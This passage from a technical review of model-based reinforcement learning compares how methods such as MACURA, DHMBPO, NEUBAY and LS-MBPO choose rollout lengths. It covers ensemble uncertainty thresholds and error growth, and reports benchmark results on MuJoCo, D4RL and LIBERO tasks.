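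Aminmansour and colleagues' remedy is to run the model backwards. Starting from a real state, the model predicts which earlier state and action could have led there, and the agent updates the value of this imagined earlier state using the value of the real one. When targets span several steps, the chain of rewards still ends in a real state, however far back the rollout goes. On a task designed to expose the problem and on three classic benchmarks, this version kept working despite model errors that made the usual forward versions fail. However, the likely earlier state depends on the policy that was acting, so a backward model can become outdated whenever the policy changes. The researchers partly avoided this by collecting the model's training data with a fixed policy.

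Interaction also doesn't help much if something other than the policy chooses the actions. TD-MPC agents act through a planner but learn values for a separate policy, so they may never try that policy's actions in the real environment. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports persistent value overestimation in such agents and reduces it by keeping the policy close to the actions in the replay buffer. The problem resembles the one that unfamiliar actions cause in offline reinforcement learning, even though these agents constantly collect new data.

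Values that experience has not corrected can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used the value function of a TD-MPC2 agent, trained without its planner, to evaluate a much stronger policy on a task where a simulated dog has to run. The value function gave nearly the same low estimate for every episode, probably because the agent's training had included no behaviour that earned more. When TD-MPC2 trained with its planner, which tries many random action sequences, the estimates were still too low, but by much less.

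This is compatible with the overestimation in the other experiments. The stronger policy came from a different algorithm, so its actions had not been selected for their high estimates. An agent's own policy favours actions with overestimated values, and trying those actions in the real environment can correct the estimates. Underestimates can last much longer because the agent rarely tries the actions it undervalues, as when a model wrongly predicts a wall in Sutton's maze.

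## Stopping rollouts by uncertainty, and when long rollouts work

Whether an agent should rely more on its dynamics model or on its value function can change from one state to the next. A model of Hopper trained on thousands of ordinary strides may predict thirty steps of another stride well, but fail after two steps of an unusual stumble. MBPO's rollout length depends only on the training epoch, so at epoch 60 the model predicts eight steps from either state. It could have predicted more of the stride accurately, and in the stumble the last six steps add bad transitions to the training data.

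*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* proposes MACURA, an algorithm that keeps MBPO's loop but sets the length of each rollout separately. A rollout stops when the predictions of the networks in the ensemble disagree.

### How MACURA ends a rollout

At every predicted step, each of the seven networks outputs a bell curve for the next state. MACURA compares all 21 pairs of these curves. For each pair, it constructs a compromise curve $\mathcal{N}_{ef}$ between the two and averages their KL divergences from it:

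$$D(\mathcal{N}_e, \mathcal{N}_f) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(\mathcal{N}_e \,\|\, \mathcal{N}_{ef}) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(\mathcal{N}_f \,\|\, \mathcal{N}_{ef}).$$

The uncertainty $u(s,a)$ is the average of $D$ over all pairs. For a single coordinate, if both curves have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are $d$ apart, the formula reduces to $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$. Suppose one network predicts a height of 1.20 for Hopper and another 1.30. With a standard deviation of 0.1, noise could easily explain the difference and $D$ is only 0.125, but with a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions contradict each other and $D$ is 12.5.

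The typical size of $u$ depends on the robot, partly because every extra coordinate can add to it, so no single threshold suits all tasks. MACURA therefore calibrates the threshold on recorded states. On most tasks it starts 400 rollouts per round, and it takes the 95th percentile of their uncertainties at the first predicted step. Writing $\hat u_j$ for this percentile in round $j$, the threshold after $K$ rounds is

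$$\kappa = \frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat u_j ,$$

where $\xi$ is a scaling factor that the user chooses for each task.

For example, if three rounds give 60, 40 and 20, and $\xi = 1$, the threshold is 40. If a rollout then has uncertainties of 12, 18, 25 and 55, MACURA keeps the first three transitions, discards the fourth and ends the rollout. It also limits every rollout to ten steps, because errors can add up even when each step passes the test.

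The average includes the early rounds, when the model was least certain, so the threshold falls more slowly than the uncertainty. This lets rollouts get longer as the model improves. On Walker2d, where MBPO always predicts one step, MACURA began with short rollouts and lengthened them during training. MACURA can reject even the first prediction, so the average rollout length can be below one step.

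Shorter rollouts produce less synthetic data, and training many times on little data can destabilise the value function. MACURA therefore makes fewer updates when its synthetic dataset is less full. On Walker2d, it reached just over 40 updates per real step by the end of training. MBPO's learning became unstable when the researchers raised it from 30 updates per real step to 40.

### What the stopping rule contributed

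MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the five MuJoCo tasks tested, especially Ant and Humanoid, and its final performance was often better than SAC's. The comparison used five random seeds per task.

However, the main comparison did not isolate the stopping rule, because MACURA explored with pink noise and MBPO acted without noise. Pink noise disturbs the robot's actions in a similar way for several steps in a row. With pink noise and its hand-tuned schedules, MBPO could compete with MACURA on some tasks. When neither algorithm used noise, MACURA still did best on most tasks. The stopping rule therefore seems to help, but less than the main comparison suggests.

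In tests on Humanoid, performance dropped substantially when the threshold was replaced with the rule from M2AC, which ranks predictions by uncertainty and keeps a fixed share. Ranking always keeps some predictions, even if all of them are bad, whereas a threshold can reject the whole batch. Keeping the threshold at 300 or 150 throughout training also failed, because the right level changed as the model improved.

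MACURA replaces MBPO's schedule with one setting, $\xi$, which still has to be tuned through trial runs. The researchers used 0.3 on Walker2d and 30 on Hopper. On Humanoid, intermediate values worked well, but high values destabilised learning, which they attribute to model exploitation. Surprisingly, low values also destabilised it. They assume this happens because a strict filter leaves such a narrow range of synthetic data that the value function overfits. If so, discarding uncertain predictions can harm learning even when many of them are wrong.

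Both MBPO and MACURA became unstable when the researchers extended training on half-cheetah from 400,000 to a million real steps.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

MACURA can't detect an error that all the networks share, such as the delivery robot's misjudged brake. Another example is the near-zero rewards that MBPO's original model predicted on the DeepMind Control Suite, where MACURA failed.

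Another weakness of MACURA is that it sets its uncertainty threshold relative to the model's own performance on recorded states, so the threshold rises if the model is poor everywhere. With $\xi = 1$ and a steady level of uncertainty, about 95 percent of first predictions pass, however bad they are. On Walker2d, $\xi = 1$ was too lenient for stable learning, so the researchers lowered it.

Some false confidence comes from the uncertainty measure rather than the networks. Researchers applied two measures to the same ensemble on a simulated pendulum and compared them with the true error. M2AC's measure, which compares one randomly chosen network with the rest, was low near the upright position, where the error was high. MACURA's measure, which compares every pair of networks, matched the error much better. When MACURA used M2AC's measure on Humanoid, it performed well up to a return of about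 7,000, but then learning collapsed.

Even a good uncertainty measure only shows whether the current prediction resembles the training data. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that Hopper recovers from a stumble. The ordinary strides that follow are familiar, so the networks agree again and the rollout continues, although Hopper would actually have fallen. Those later transitions may still be useful, because MBPO and MACURA train on each transition separately, and the earlier error doesn't make a correctly predicted stride wrong. The false recovery is harmful because it links the stumble to valuable states, which makes stumbling look safe.

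The same group's later work, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addresses errors that build up in this way. Its method, Infoprop, tracks the model error accumulated along a rollout and stops the rollout when it grows too large. It also separates the model's uncertainty from the environment's noise and reduces that uncertainty's effect on the predicted states. This allowed substantially longer rollouts on MuJoCo tasks. But Infoprop still has to estimate the model's error from the ensemble, so an error that all the networks share remains hard to detect.

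### One length for reaching states, another for estimating values

The right length for a rollout also depends on its purpose. A rollout can generate states that the current policy would visit, and it can supply predicted rewards for a value estimate. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses a separate rollout for each purpose.

Their algorithm, DHMBPO, starts from random states in the replay buffer and follows the current policy for 20 predicted steps. It stores the states it reaches, draws some of them at random, and starts a second rollout of five steps from each. The five predicted rewards and the value estimate at the end add up to a value-expansion target for the value function. DHMBPO also trains the policy to increase this sum by calculating how a small change in each action would alter the predicted states and rewards that follow.

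That calculation is why the second rollout is kept short. The effect of an early action passes through every later prediction, and the sensitivities of those predictions multiply. If each step amplifies a change by a factor of 1.5, the effect grows about 8-fold over five steps and more than 3,000-fold over 20. The policy updates then become very noisy even if the predictions are accurate. The first rollout involves no such calculation, so it can be longer.

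On five Gym tasks with eight seeds, DHMBPO needed the least real experience, although Kubo and colleagues elsewhere describe its efficiency as comparable to MACURA's. The difference in computing time is much clearer, with DHMBPO taking 3.3 to 5.2 hours for 500,000 real steps and MACURA taking 33 to 104 hours. This is mainly because DHMBPO makes one update per real step, compared with 20 for MACURA on Humanoid. DHMBPO also used the same settings on every task.

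Kubo and colleagues tested whether both rollouts were necessary by removing each in turn on ten tasks from Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Without the 20-step rollout, the agent learned more slowly on difficult tasks such as Humanoid and Walker2d. This is good evidence for the longer rollout, because both versions used the same five-step targets and differed only in the states they started from.

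Without the five-step rollout, the agent did notably worse on all ten tasks. That version resembles MBPO with 20-step rollouts, but it made only one update per real step, far fewer than MBPO normally does. It improved with more updates, so the result is better evidence about the efficiency of five-step targets than about the quality of MBPO's synthetic data.

Kubo and colleagues also tested the value function directly. They froze a trained policy and model, retrained the value function from scratch, and compared its estimates with real returns for 256 recorded state-action pairs. On three Gym tasks, training on states from the 20-step rollout gave clearly lower errors than training only on states from the replay buffer, especially early on. The test pairs also came from the buffer, which should have favoured the buffer-only version.

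Even so, DHMBPO's value targets are short. After five steps, the final value estimate has a weight of 0.95 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so most of the target comes from the value function.

### Rollouts of hundreds of steps from a fixed dataset

The strongest case for long rollouts comes from NEUBAY, the offline algorithm that Ni and colleagues developed without a penalty on uncertain predictions.

A choice between two slot machines shows why a penalty for uncertainty can do harm. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty will never try the second. NEUBAY instead trains an agent on many models that fit the data but differ in their predictions for the second machine. The agent remembers past results, so it learns to try the unfamiliar machine and return to the first if the results are poor. In a test, this lowered the reward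 slightly when the second machine was worse and raised it a lot when it was better.

For robots, NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 100 networks, each representing one possible version of the environment. It uses the same network for a whole rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at every step. A policy could therefore exploit one network's error throughout a rollout, but across the training data it has to perform well under all 100.

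A rollout starts from a recorded state and ends when the networks disagree more than they do on any transition in the dataset, or when the episode ends. This threshold allows much longer rollouts than a cut-off at the 90th percentile of the recorded uncertainties. If a rollout stays among familiar states and each step has an independent 10 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, it will last about ten steps on average. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it will last about 1,000. The 90th-percentile cut-off therefore produces short rollouts even if the model is accurate, and in the experiments they lasted roughly one to ten steps.

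With the most lenient threshold, rollouts were far longer than MBPO's. Their 75th-percentile length was between 64 and 512 steps on 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. On these tasks, the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps.

Ni and colleagues varied the threshold and also tried fixed rollout lengths. The table gives average scores on simulated robots from D4RL and from NeoRL, a similar collection with less varied behaviour. The averages for fixed lengths are calculated here from the scores for individual datasets.

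| When rollouts end | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Above the highest recorded uncertainty | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from longer rollouts. Lengthening them from 10 steps to 256 raised the D4RL average by about 46 points, and stopping them based on uncertainty instead of after 256 steps added about 10 more. On NeoRL, the uncertainty rule added only about two points.

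The short versions failed because they overestimated values, as expected from the edge-of-reach problem. Half-cheetah was again an exception, still scoring 98.7 on the medium-expert dataset with ten-step rollouts, while Hopper scored 3.2. The learning algorithm mattered much less than rollout length. NEUBAY normally trains its policy with REDQ. Replacing REDQ with SAC lowered the D4RL average from 80 to about 70, and also using the 90th-percentile threshold lowered it to about 24.

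NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It scored 106.4 on Walker2d medium, where the previous best was 95.5, but led by only 81.1 to 81.0 on NeoRL's medium half-cheetah dataset. In each of the four groups of tasks, at least one rival that penalises uncertainty or otherwise discourages unfamiliar actions had a higher average. The highest averages among these rivals were 83.6 on the D4RL robots and 73.3 on NeoRL.

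The results therefore show that long rollouts can replace a penalty, but not that they are generally better. Adding a moderate penalty to NEUBAY still helped on some datasets, and on Hopper medium it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY fell furthest behind in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. NEUBAY averaged about 29 there, compared with about 65 for the best model-based method, and almost never reached the goal in the large mazes. A longer rollout helps little if it never reaches a reward or if the model can't predict collisions with the walls.

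Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do. Such tuning is common in offline research, and the rival methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

### How layer normalisation stops errors from exploding

Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful in Janner and colleagues' Hopper experiments, so NEUBAY's success needs an explanation. One likely reason is layer normalisation inside the dynamics model. In simplified form, the network predicts

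$$\hat s' = s + W^\top\,\text{ReLU}(\text{LN}(\psi(s,a))),$$

where $\psi(s,a)$ is a list of $k$ internal signals, LN rescales them, ReLU sets negative signals to zero, and $W$ contains the output weights. After rescaling, the signals always have a combined magnitude of $\sqrt{k}$, however extreme the input is. A single step can therefore change the state by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$, and $H$ steps can change it by at most $H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$.

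Without this limit, a faulty state with very large coordinates can produce even larger changes at the next step. If each step increases the state's size by a tenth, the state grows more than 100-fold in 50 steps. With layer normalisation, it can grow at most linearly.

Ni and colleagues trained models on six datasets and tested each on three kinds of behaviour: random actions, a mixture from an agent's replay buffer, and a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. For each of the 18 combinations, they replayed 200 recorded action sequences in the model without an uncertainty limit. Without layer normalisation, the worst errors exploded in 16 combinations and the median error in 12. Layer normalisation prevented all of these explosions.

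Models trained on narrow datasets, from one partly trained policy or from that policy and an expert, exploded faster than models trained on the more varied replay-buffer data. The two combinations that did not explode both used models trained on the varied data and tested on random actions, which that data included. Consistent with this, NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of seven datasets of medium quality with varied behaviour, but on only three of 15 with narrow behaviour.

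A bounded prediction can still be wrong, since a model that always predicts no movement would satisfy the bound. The test also used recorded actions, so it left out the additional errors that arise when a policy reacts to a wrongly predicted state, which were large in Lambert and colleagues' experiments.

NEUBAY's second safeguard is its uncertainty limit, but its uncertainty estimates often tracked actual error only roughly. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.6 in five of the 18 combinations. Ni and colleagues argue that this matters less for a cut-off than for a penalty, because a cut-off only has to separate severe errors from the rest, whereas a penalty changes the reward at every step. The cut-off still depends on the networks disagreeing when a severe error occurs.

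### When one prediction covers several steps

A rollout can also cover more time if each prediction spans several steps, as in LS-MBPO, the method from *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*. A pretrained robot policy turns a camera image and a written instruction into a block of actions. The policy can't continue from the model's predictions because they are compressed latent states, not images good enough to use as inputs.

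LS-MBPO therefore uses the pretrained policy only once per rollout, at the recorded starting state. It divides the resulting block of actions into subchunks of $h$ actions. A second, much smaller policy corrects each subchunk, and the model then makes a single prediction of the latent state after all $h$ actions. The small policy uses this prediction to correct the next subchunk. If $h$ is 5, a 50-step rollout needs only ten chained predictions.

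LS-MBPO worked better with 50-step rollouts than with shorter ones. Its model predicts a subchunk of five steps at once and feeds its output back in only once per subchunk, so these rollouts are much shorter when measured by how often the model reuses its own predictions. However, predicting five steps at once can be harder than predicting one.

The earlier bound for deterministic dynamics makes the trade-off precise. Suppose a one-step model has an error of 0.01 and each step can stretch an existing error by 10 percent. After 50 steps, the bound is 11.6. Now replace the one-step model with one that predicts ten steps at a time. Each of its five predictions can stretch an existing error by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. If its error per prediction equals the one-step model's bound after ten steps, 0.159, the total is

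$$0.159 \times (1 + 2.6 + 2.6^2 + 2.6^3 + 2.6^4) \approx 11.6,$$

using the unrounded factors. The bound has not changed at all. If direct prediction reduces the ten-step error to 0.05, the total falls to about 3.7. Predicting in chunks therefore helps only if the model predicts a chunk more accurately than it would by chaining single steps, and the smaller number of predictions proves nothing by itself.

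Song and colleagues' policy commits to a whole block of actions in advance, whereas the small policy in LS-MBPO can react after every subchunk. Longer subchunks mean fewer chained predictions but give the policy fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Besides using chunks, LS-MBPO controls errors by gradually feeding the model more of its own predictions as inputs during training, while still taking the targets from real trajectories. This resembles Talvitie's Hallucinated Replay and prepares the model for the inputs it will get in a rollout.

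On LIBERO Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, LS-MBPO succeeded in 71.2 percent of attempts, compared with 64.4 percent for a method that predicts images and retrains the whole pretrained policy. The two methods differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the rollouts contributed.

### What remains short in the long rollouts

All of these methods start their rollouts from real states, as MBPO does. LS-MBPO also chooses which states to start from, to compensate for its short rollouts. Early in training, it favours states near the end of a task, because a rollout from the beginning might never reach a reward. Later it moves the starting states towards the beginning. A separate network estimates how close each state is to the end, but LS-MBPO does not use that estimate as a reward, because the policy could learn to exploit its errors.

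Methods that use many predicted steps also restrict how they use them. DHMBPO's 20-step rollout only supplies starting states, and its value targets contain five predicted steps. MACURA stops after ten steps even if the networks still agree. NEUBAY has no such limit, but its model still predicts one step at a time and its value function learns from single transitions. Because a long rollout continues past most of the states it reaches, the agent learns those states' values instead of only using them as targets.

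NEUBAY's rollouts are much longer than MBPO's, but its training relies more on real data. On 11 of the 12 D4RL robot datasets, its best setting gave real transitions at least half of the weight in training. A real-data share of about 5 percent, as in MBPO, often gave poor results.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY only on fixed datasets. An online version could also correct overestimated values through new experience, so it might gain less from long rollouts but would still be exposed to their model errors.
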